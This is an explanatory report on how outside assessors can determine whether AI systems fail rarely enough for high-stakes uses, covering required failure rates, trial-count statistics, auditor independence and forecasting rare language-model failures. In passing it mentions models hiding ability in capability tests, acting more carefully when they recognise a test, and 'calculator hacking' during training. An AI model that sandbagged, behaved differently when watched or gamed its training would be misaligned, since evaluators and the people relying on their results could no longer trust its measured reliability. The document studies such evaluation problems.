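# Independent assessment of whether AI systems are reliable enough for high-stakes uses

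## The gap between required and demonstrated reliability, and who can assess it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, flag benefit claims as fraud, draft court filings, steer cars and help armed forces choose targets. Mistakes in this work can damage people's health, deprive them of liberty or kill them. Independent assessment of reliability means that someone outside the company that makes a system determines whether it fails rarely enough for its intended use. People who buy food, household goods or company shares already depend on outside checks. Brundage and co-authors (2026) point out that the checks on AI are less rigorous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a joint text from nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. A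 third-party evaluator is a person or organization that assesses a system for others and did not build it and does not sell or use it.

### Terms

An assessment starts from the scope of use, meaning the tasks, users, inputs, conditions and authority to act that a system has in practice. Software that reads mammograms has one scope when a radiologist also reads every image, and another when it alone decides which women to call back. The scope determines the required reliability, which is the highest acceptable rate of each kind of failure. Each kind needs its own limit because some failures do more harm than others. A screening programme may accept many needless call-backs to avoid one missed tumour.

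Demonstrated reliability is the failure rate that the evidence supports, stated with its margin of error and the conditions of the measurement. Two wrong answers in 100 test cases give a measured failure rate of 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 7%. These figures apply only to cases like those tested.

A reliability gap exists when a system's demonstrated reliability falls short of the reliability required. Each gap is specific to one system in one scope of use. It can exist because the system fails too often, or because nobody has tested it enough to know. A hospital that must decide now whether to use the system is in much the same position in both cases, because it lacks evidence that the system is reliable enough.

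### Where the distinction comes from

In much of the early debate about AI ethics, people assumed that the systems worked. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, called this the functionality assumption. They found it in guidelines that covered how to make the public trust AI but not how to make AI dependable. They also found it in audits of hiring software, which compared selection rates between groups and rarely checked whether the software could pick good employees.

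To show how often the assumption breaks down, they took a repository of more than 800 incidents, compiled largely by journalists, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

- Impossible tasks, where no data could support the prediction. One research group announced software that would infer criminality from a face.
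- Engineering failures. Idaho built a formula for disability assistance from historical records after throwing out two-thirds of them as faulty. The maker of a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm let owners silence it with a wave of the hand, then discovered that other movements could switch it off too.
- Failures after deployment, when a system meets conditions its designers did not plan for. A Google search on what to do during a seizure returned a list of things not to do.
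- Communication failures, where sellers overstate or misdescribe the product. The start-up ScaleFactor sold automated bookkeeping that accountants were largely doing by hand.

The collection shows that each class of failure happens, but it cannot give a rate for any of them because press reports do not count the systems that worked. The paper also dismissed worries about AI too capable to control as extremely premature. Four years of progress have made that judgement outdated, but the four classes of failure do not depend on it.

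Raji and colleagues found it hard to define a working product. Fitness for the intended use fails as a definition when that use is impossible, and agreement with the vendor's specification fails when the specification would not solve the buyer's problem. Meeting stakeholders' expectations is too broad a definition, because nearly every complaint about AI would then count as a product failure. This difficulty is a good reason to derive the requirement from the use and its possible harms rather than from the vendor's claims.

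By 2024, chatbots could do many tasks that earlier products had botched, and the debate shifted from whether AI worked to how reliably it worked. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, described capability and reliability as "somewhat orthogonal". Capability is what a system can do on at least some attempts. An AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time has the capability, they wrote, but is not reliable, and the methods that brought it to 90% are unlikely to bring it to 100%. Repeated attempts make at least one success more likely, which helps anyone who can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can let an AI system try a thousand times and keep the one proof that passes, but a traveller with no such check might not discover a wrong booking until they reach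 the airport.

### Why 90% can be enough and not enough

Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, to process 1,000 repeat prescriptions a week, and the agent gets 900 right. If a pharmacist reviews every one and catches 95 of the 100 errors, five wrong prescriptions reach patients. Whether five is tolerable depends on the drugs, but the pharmacist may well save hours and make fewer mistakes than before. If the agent sends prescriptions out unattended, 100 wrong ones reach patients every week. The agent has not changed. What has gone is the human backstop, a person whose job is to catch the system's errors before they take effect. (The figure of 95 assumes a pharmacist who stays alert through 900 correct prescriptions, and that needs a test of its own.)

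Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Whether failures are predictable affects how much people have to check. If all 100 errors were on liquid medicines for children, the pharmacy could have a person handle those and leave the rest to the agent. If an error can occur anywhere, someone has to check all 1,000.

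Average accuracy doesn't show how a system fails. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and an agent that fails on any task one time in ten can both score 90%. The score also counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one error each. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, therefore asks for consistency as well as accuracy, so that the same input yields the same output. Consistency alone is worth little, because a system that gives the same wrong dose every time is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues add robustness to altered conditions, warning signs before a failure, and limits on how bad a failure can get. They found that these properties had improved less than accuracy.

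Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a February 2026 post, that reliability would stop being an issue, even for unattended high-stakes work, if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. However, they acknowledge that a linear extrapolation of their own results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

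### Four ways a gap opens

Often nobody has stated how reliable a system must be. For example, a county might buy software to rank reports of child neglect by urgency without specifying how many urgent reports it may place near the bottom. Testers can measure how often this happens, but without a limit to compare the result with, they can't tell whether the software is reliable enough. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for system designers about which criteria define success and why they measure it that way.

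Use can also spread beyond the tested conditions. For example, a hospital might test a chest X-ray reader on adults, and two years later the children's ward might be using it too. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, so the same set of questions covers secondary and unintended uses. Raji and colleagues cite a real case in which police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.

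The evidence for a system's reliability can be weaker than the seller claims. For example, a vendor might advertise 98% accuracy for a transcription tool after testing it on forty studio recordings picked by its own staff. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for authorising AI systems on recorded evidence, warns that a record can satisfy all its rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

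Finally, the system or its surroundings may change after the test. For example, a supplier might replace the model in a court's interpreting software after it has passed an evaluation, without telling the court. Monitoring after release should catch such changes, but *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that a prospective study for surveillance after release was reported for only 62. Some makers may monitor more than they disclose.

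### Approving a use instead of a model

If the reliability gap is specific to a system in a particular use, approval should be too. Konrad and colleagues argue for this kind of approval rather than a requirement that developers explain a model's inner workings before anyone may use it in medicine, credit or criminal justice. They value such explanations as evidence but object to making them the deciding test. In one clinical study they cite, researchers found a 53-point gap between how well a model's internal signals registered a hazard and how well its answers reflected it, and reading the signals did not correct the answers.

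"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" mainly argues that AI ability is uneven across similar tasks. In its field experiment, management consultants with AI did better on many assignments, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. A good result on one assignment therefore did not show that AI would help with the next. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models will have different weak spots, and finding them requires testing the use in question.

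Konrad and colleagues also point out that societies license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the threat of losing the licence. The comparison helps answer the demand to explain how AI systems work, but it gives less support to narrow approvals, because a medical licence is fairly broad. It can be broad because a surgeon who does one operation well can usually judge whether to attempt a similar one. AI systems' uneven abilities undermine that inference, so the case for narrow approvals has to rest mostly on this unevenness.

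The proposed scheme has six conditions: a defined field of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named responsible party, a route of appeal for the people affected, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each condition scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if not. The deployment's score is the lowest of the six, so a diagnostic tool with excellent test results but no monitoring plan scores 0.

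General-purpose models have thousands of uses, and approving each one separately could overwhelm any assessor. Konrad and colleagues would place the duty on whoever builds the model into a consequential workflow, which also covers models that anyone can download. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would reduce the burden by matching scrutiny to risk. If one model screens job applicants and drafts emails, only the screening may need an outside check. The finding from such a check would apply only to a stated version, purpose, set of users and division of authority between person and machine, and an updated model would need a fresh review. For uses that have no workable check, Konrad and colleagues would prohibit unattended use but still let the model advise a named, accountable person.

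### Who assesses, and what "independent" means

The developer tests an AI system first and has the most information about it. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, judged companies' own evaluations more mature than outside ones but unlikely to be enough, since a company may judge itself leniently. The buyer knows the workplace and often holds the system's logs, but seldom has the developer's information. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on its contractor for data about the agency's own system and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely records.

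Third-party evaluators may work with or without an invitation. They often conduct audits, which are structured checks against stated claims or standards that end in a reported judgement. The first audit question NTIA suggests is whether the system is fit for purpose in its intended, likely or actual setting. Certifiers compare a product or an organisation with a written standard and issue a mark for others to rely on, but the mark can be no better than the standard behind it. Regulators can demand evidence and keep a product off the market, as the FDA can with medical devices. Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, study individual failures in detail after harm has occurred, but learn very little about how often such failures happen.

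"Independent" can refer to money, access, freedom to publish or power to act, and few assessors have all four. A university group that buys a product at list price can publish what it likes but can't inspect how the system works inside. A firm under contract to the developer may have full access but need permission to publish. Neither can order the product withdrawn. Kalkar and colleagues illustrate the problem of financial dependence with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when banks paid for the ratings of their own securities and went to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. To improve access, they want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material.

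Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the yes-or-no label with grades from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first grades who controls the auditor: self-review (0), a second team in the same reporting line (1), an outside firm that the audited company pays (2), or an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access (3). The second covers technology shared by the auditor and the audited system, which matters when the auditor is itself an AI system. The third grades how hard it would be for the audited company to alter the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

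The technology scale rests on a formula from survey sampling. If *n* auditors have a correlation *ρ* between their misses, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten AI auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a high grade reflects only independence, so an auditor who earns one can still ask the wrong question.

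### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Much outside testing of the most advanced models is concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than with reliability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes third-party assessments that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and the measures that contain them. US legislation has a similar focus. Of the enacted state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits, and it concerns catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues fear that the profession will be good at answering developers' questions but poorly equipped to help a hospital or an employer decide what to deploy. They work for evaluation organisations and would gain from a wider market, but the laws they list support their account of where attention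 has gone.

If a model hides its ability, it will look safer than it is in a dangerous-capability test, but less reliable than it is in a reliability test. A model that recognises a test and takes more care can pass a reliability test it should fail. Showing that a system is reliable also takes more evidence than showing that it is dangerous. One success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but a tester needs tens of thousands of prescriptions to show that a system gets a drug dose wrong less than once in 10,000.

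## Theory: the failure rate a use can tolerate and the trials needed to show it

Before testing a system, an assessor has to work out what failure rate its use can tolerate, because that rate determines how many trials the test needs. An invented example is a health service's telephone triage system, which questions callers about their symptoms and then sends an ambulance, books an appointment or gives advice for care at home. It takes 200,000 calls a year, of which 10,000 are emergencies.

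### From a use to a number

The assessment starts with a written scope. Makers of driverless cars call theirs an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. An assessor may need to assess a very narrow part of it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a city junction with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. The triage system's scope might be adults who call about themselves, in English, on a clear line, with a named version of the software. A parent calling about a baby falls outside that scope, so the system has to pass the call to a nurse. The scope also determines which calls belong in the test.

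The next step is to list the hazards and grade them by severity. The system can leave someone at home with a heart attack, delay an urgent case by a day, or send an ambulance to a person with indigestion. Each hazard needs its own limit. Suppose the service can handle 1,900 needless ambulance trips a year. Since 190,000 calls a year are not emergencies, the system may send an ambulance on at most 1% of them. The limit for missed emergencies must be far lower. Assessors can check these two limits only if the log records the two failures separately, rather than marking both as "wrong".

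Someone then has to judge how much harm is tolerable, because this can't be calculated. In the example, the health authority settles on two harmful misses a year. This has to be a long-run average because, if misses arrive at random, a service that averages two a year will have three or more in about one year out of three. If the authority wanted 19 years out of 20 to have no more than two misses each, it would have to aim for an average of 0.8 a year.

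The rest is arithmetic. Staff who review the calls catch half of the system's misses, and the authority treats every miss that gets past them as harmful. If *H* is the tolerable number of harmful misses, *E* the number of emergencies and *c* the share of misses that staff catch, the highest tolerable miss rate is

*p* = *H* / (*E* × (1 − *c*)) = 2 / (10,000 × 0.5) = 0.0004.

The system may miss 4 emergencies in 10,000.

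The least certain figure in this calculation is probably the share of misses that staff catch. If they catch nine in ten, the system can be allowed to miss 20 in 10,000, but if they catch only one in four, it can be allowed fewer than 3. Only experiments with people checking the system can measure this share. The calls that mislead the software may well mislead the staff too.

### How industry and aviation set their limits

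IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, uses the same method. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. The automatic shutdown can then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. The standard groups these failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that is needed no more than about once a year, SIL 1 covers failure rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The reactor's shutdown system needs SIL 3.

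Equipment that acts more often is rated on a different scale, in dangerous failures per hour. The scale runs from 1 in 100,000 hours at the lenient end of SIL 1 to 1 in a billion hours at the strict end of SIL 4. It applies to the triage system, which handles 10,000 emergencies a year. Four misses a year is one about every 2,200 hours, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. Rating the system by its misses per emergency, 4 in 10,000, would wrongly place it in SIL 3.

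For cars, Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the situation arises. Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm, so it corresponds to the human backstop in the triage sum. The ratings determine a grade, which sets how rigorous and independent the development and checking must be.

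The best-known target comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from airliners' historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, so regulators allowed the systems one accident per ten million hours and divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that, under this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure. They considered the target reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems. They also noted that it left out software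 faults.

The choice of measure also matters. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggested setting the limit per flight instead of per hour. For air traffic control, they thought total downtime was a poor measure because a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones.

### An absolute limit or a human benchmark

An authority could avoid deciding how much harm is tolerable by requiring only that the system do at least as well as the people it replaces. If the service's nurses miss 20 emergencies in 10,000, the system could miss up to 20 in 10,000 and still pass.

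The case for this benchmark is strongest when an absolute limit would exclude a system that is better than current practice. A system that misses 8 in 10,000 fails the limit of 4, but using the nurses instead means 12 more missed emergencies in every 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that because human surgeons fail fairly often, even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

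However, the human failure rate is an estimate, and it depends on which people it covers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. That average includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate, and drunk drivers. A self-driving car that only matches it may be more dangerous than a sober driver in an ordinary car. Minor failures are even harder to benchmark because many go unreported. The study cites an estimate that official figures leave out 60% of crashes.

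An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Nurses' misses may be spread across all kinds of callers, while a system with as many misses might miss most callers with a particular accent.

A human benchmark makes sense for a system that takes over an existing task, provided that someone has measured the system and the humans on the same cases. It doesn't help with a task that nobody did before, where any harm the system causes adds to the total. The triage authority could use both kinds of target. It might admit a system that clearly beats the nurses, under close supervision, and relax that supervision only once the system meets the target of 4 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, accepted that some systems might enter service under looser requirements. They wanted this decided openly as a question of acceptable risk, not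 by experts stretching the technical evidence.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose the system misses each emergency with probability *p*, and the result of one call has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* emergencies without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a system right at the limit would seldom get through. If "seldom" means 5% of the time, then

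(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For the triage system, *p* is 0.0004, so *n* is about 7,500 emergencies. One call in 20 is an emergency, so a tester who takes calls as they come needs about 150,000 calls, or nine months of the service's traffic.

The same rule shows why a small test is not enough. If a vendor tests the system on 500 emergencies and it misses none, the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is no more than 3/500, or 0.6%, which is fifteen times what this use can tolerate. A system with that rate could get a perfect score on the vendor's test and still miss 60 emergencies a year, 30 of which would get past the staff.

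Even a test of 7,500 emergencies provides little evidence about small groups of callers. If 2% of the emergencies involve an interpreter, the test includes 150 such calls, and no failures among them would support an upper limit of just 2% on the failure rate for that group. An authority that wants the same assurance for callers with interpreters as for callers overall has to collect 7,500 emergencies involving interpreters.

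The 5% is a convention, and it corresponds to what statisticians call 95% confidence. The tester needs about 11,500 emergencies for 99% confidence and about 1,700 for 50% confidence, a level that Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes accept for components.

A good system can easily fail this test. One that misses 2 emergencies in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 7,500 without a miss. When a miss does occur, the tester can carry on, but the total has to grow. For one miss the equation becomes

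(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05,

and its solution for the triage system is about 11,900 emergencies. More misses raise the total further:

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed to support 4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 15,700 |
| 3 | 19,400 |

The tester should choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 7,500 trials, sees one miss and then extends the test to 11,900 gives the system a second opportunity to pass. For a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, this raises the probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%, and each further extension raises it more.

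### How errors compound

A triage call can count as one trial, but an agent may take 100 steps to finish one task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get about 9,999 steps in 10,000 right.

If a program fails on each input with probability *p*, it fails at least once in *n* inputs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this formula at NASA to convert a limit on the probability of failure during a whole flight into a limit for a single computation. A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep its chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, it can fail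 on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15.

The figure of 37% assumes that errors occur independently at each step. Without that assumption, an agent that gets 99% of steps right could finish anywhere from 0 to 99% of its tasks. It would finish 99% if all its errors fell on one task in 100, and none if it made exactly one error in every task.

The steps in a real agent's work are not independent, so whole tasks can succeed more or less often than they would if the steps were. An agent can notice and repair its errors, and one that repairs half of them would finish about 61% of tasks. But an early mistake can also spoil later steps, as when an agent opens the wrong patient's record and then works carefully from it. An assessor who wants to know how often whole tasks succeed should therefore measure that directly rather than calculate it from the error rate per step.

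### The limits of testing

Under the 3/*p* rule, showing a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 takes a manageable number of trials, but showing a rate of one in a billion takes far too many to run. Butler and Finelli considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

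Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. On their assumptions, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of running for a billion more.

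Both papers examined whether developers could get around the problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures the program's total running time was 22 times the average time between failures it had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. They also cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of one experimental program and found that it would need 23 fixes to reach the flight-control target, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

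Redundancy, such as having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, helps less than it seems to. Experiments have shown that the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every team. A developer's good record also proves little. If the last ten products of a development method all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, the formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly.

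Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. Certifiers responded by asking for good development practices instead of proof of the failure rate. IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that practitioners still did not agree on what following the recommended practices showed about a system's failure rate. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system for one proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the system designed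 for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Today's fleets are far larger and would cover the same miles sooner. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars cause no more of them than human drivers do.

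Testing is still feasible for some AI systems despite these results. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system acts once a month and each trial takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target needs only 16 days. A triage system is closer to this case than to an aircraft. Given enough computers, a tester could run it on 7,500 recorded emergencies in an afternoon. Collecting the emergencies and establishing the right answer to each takes longer. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini similarly observed that, for software in general, cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about whether testers could trust the test equipment and the answer key.

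### Counting evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nothing is known about a car before its first mile. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that developers have usually run simulations, and may have fitted a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional means. One of the group repeated the objection in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writing that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions that support confidence in it before it goes on the road.

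Bayesian statistics can take account of such evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a whole prior, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on the prior's details. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some design goal, and a floor below which the rate can't go. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the system among all those that fit these statements.

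If the test is clean, the least favourable prior is simple. It supposes that a system that meets the design goal only just meets it, and that one that misses the goal is only just worse than the required limit. Let *θ* be the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets the design goal *ε*. For 95% confidence afterwards, the number of clean trials is approximately

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*).

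Suppose the triage system's designers aimed for 4 misses in 100,000, ten times better than required. An assessor who is already 90% confident that they succeeded needs about 2,100 emergencies without a miss, instead of 7,500. One who is only 10% confident needs about 14,300. For driverless cars meant to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the confident assessor needs 69 million miles and the doubtful one 476 million, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

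A single failure can cancel the reduction in required trials. Suppose the confident triage assessor has set the floor at one miss in a million and then sees one miss. The total needed rises from 2,100 emergencies to about 16,900, compared with 11,900 under the ordinary calculation. A miss is so unlikely in a system close to the floor that seeing one counts heavily against the original confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. After 43 deaths, their method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that requires about 5 billion under the classical method.

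Salako and Muhammad show that the type of failure also matters. They modelled a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor would calculate that a modest amount of further clean running is enough to restore confidence. If the log also records the type, and the assessor had no grounds for ruling out that this type was practically impossible, no amount of clean running is enough. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type, confidence can recover, but in one case this takes about a thousand times as much running as the assessor would calculate from the less detailed log. These are worst-case results, but they show that a simplified log can make an assessor overconfident even when the method is cautious.

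The reply to Kalra and Paddock is sound, but it works only if the prior can be justified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends the method only if confidence is already relatively high. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. The designers of a triage system built on a language model would also struggle to justify prior confidence of 90%, unless it had a separate and simpler safeguard, such as a rule that sends every caller who mentions chest pain to a nurse. An outside evaluator should also ask who supplied the figure, because a vendor who persuades the evaluator to start at 90% instead of 10% shortens the test by more than 12,000 emergencies.

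### When the trials differ from real use

All of these calculations assume that the test calls are a fair sample of the calls the system will take. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Department of the Air Force, says AI models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. They will also meet conditions absent from the test data. If the recordings come from one city in summer, the test gives little evidence of how the system will handle calls about winter flu in a farming region.

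A subtler fault of recordings is that the callers were answering a nurse's questions. The triage system would ask different ones, and nobody knows what the callers would have said. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar difficulty with driverless cars. When a safety monitor brakes, the crash it may have prevented never happens, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have followed without the braking. For the triage system, the hard cases are the callers it sends home, because someone has to find out what became of them. If that follow-up finds only 80% of the misses, the tester needs about 9,400 emergencies with no miss found, instead of 7,500.

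Failures may also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons: inputs that cause failure tend to resemble each other and arrive together, one failure can corrupt a program's internal state, and conditions can worsen steadily, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. During an outbreak of a disease with unusual early symptoms, the triage system might miss one patient after another.

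Clustering weakens the test. Suppose the 7,500 emergencies fall into groups of ten similar calls, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The survey-sampling formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander applied to auditors counts each group as 1.8 independent calls and the whole test as about 1,400. If the system made no errors, the test would then support an upper limit of roughly 0.2% on the failure rate, which is five times too high.

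Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent, and who starts with too little confidence in the system, can lose confidence as trials without failures accumulate. This happens because, past a certain point, a long run without failures looks more like evidence that the trials were repeating each other than evidence of reliability. They advise assessors to check, before testing, whether their initial confidence is high enough for the test to be useful.

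Failures that come in clusters can also overwhelm the people meant to catch them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets at dead traffic signals. Carchidi reports that the sudden, widespread failures appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Triage staff who catch half of the misses on a normal night may catch a much smaller share when many arrive in an hour.

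### When the system changes before the test ends

A live trial at the triage service would take nine months to collect 7,500 emergencies. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the supplier updates the model. If updates come every three months, each version is tested on only 2,500 emergencies, a third of what the test requires.

An update can make a system worse, although developers usually reply that updates improve it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that gaining confidence in a fix seems to require running the program for a long time afterwards. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of gradual improvement to 528 occasions when Waymo's test cars had handed control back to a driver. They considered the forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A change could raise the failure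 rate sharply, and the model's forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure.

Traditional military testing, in which a system passes a development phase and then an operational phase before entering service, is a poor fit for software that its makers keep retraining. The National Academies' committee recommends testing throughout a system's life. For the triage service, that could mean running every new version through an archive of emergencies. The archive must stay hidden from the supplier and have new cases added regularly, or the supplier will end up tuning the system to it.

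Salako and Muhammad describe two further options. An assessor can carry over evidence from the old version if there is a good argument that the new one is at least as reliable. The service can also expand in stages, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low. It might begin by running the system alongside the nurses without acting on its output, so that every emergency counts towards the test but no caller depends on the system.

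### Estimating rare failures of language models

Testers can run a language model through the same situation thousands of times at little cost, which they can't do with an aircraft. In 2026, researchers used this to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure.

The most direct approach is to make the test resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and from the counts forecast how often each kind would occur after release. Across three models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use.

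The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a way of gaming its training that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the software tools available to the model, and less to changes in what users asked. Assuming that each rate would match the previous model's did no worse overall than the simulation, though the simulation was usually better where a rate had changed by half or more. The researchers were forecasting their own company's models, but they found that public collections of conversations also gave useful, if weaker, forecasts, so outside evaluators could try the method.

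A factor of five is a wide margin of error for the triage system, because a forecast of 4 misses in 10,000 would be compatible with a true rate of 20 in 10,000. To be safe, an authority would have to ask for a forecast below 1 in 10,000.

Another approach makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built unsafe versions of a model by altering its internal activity. They drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

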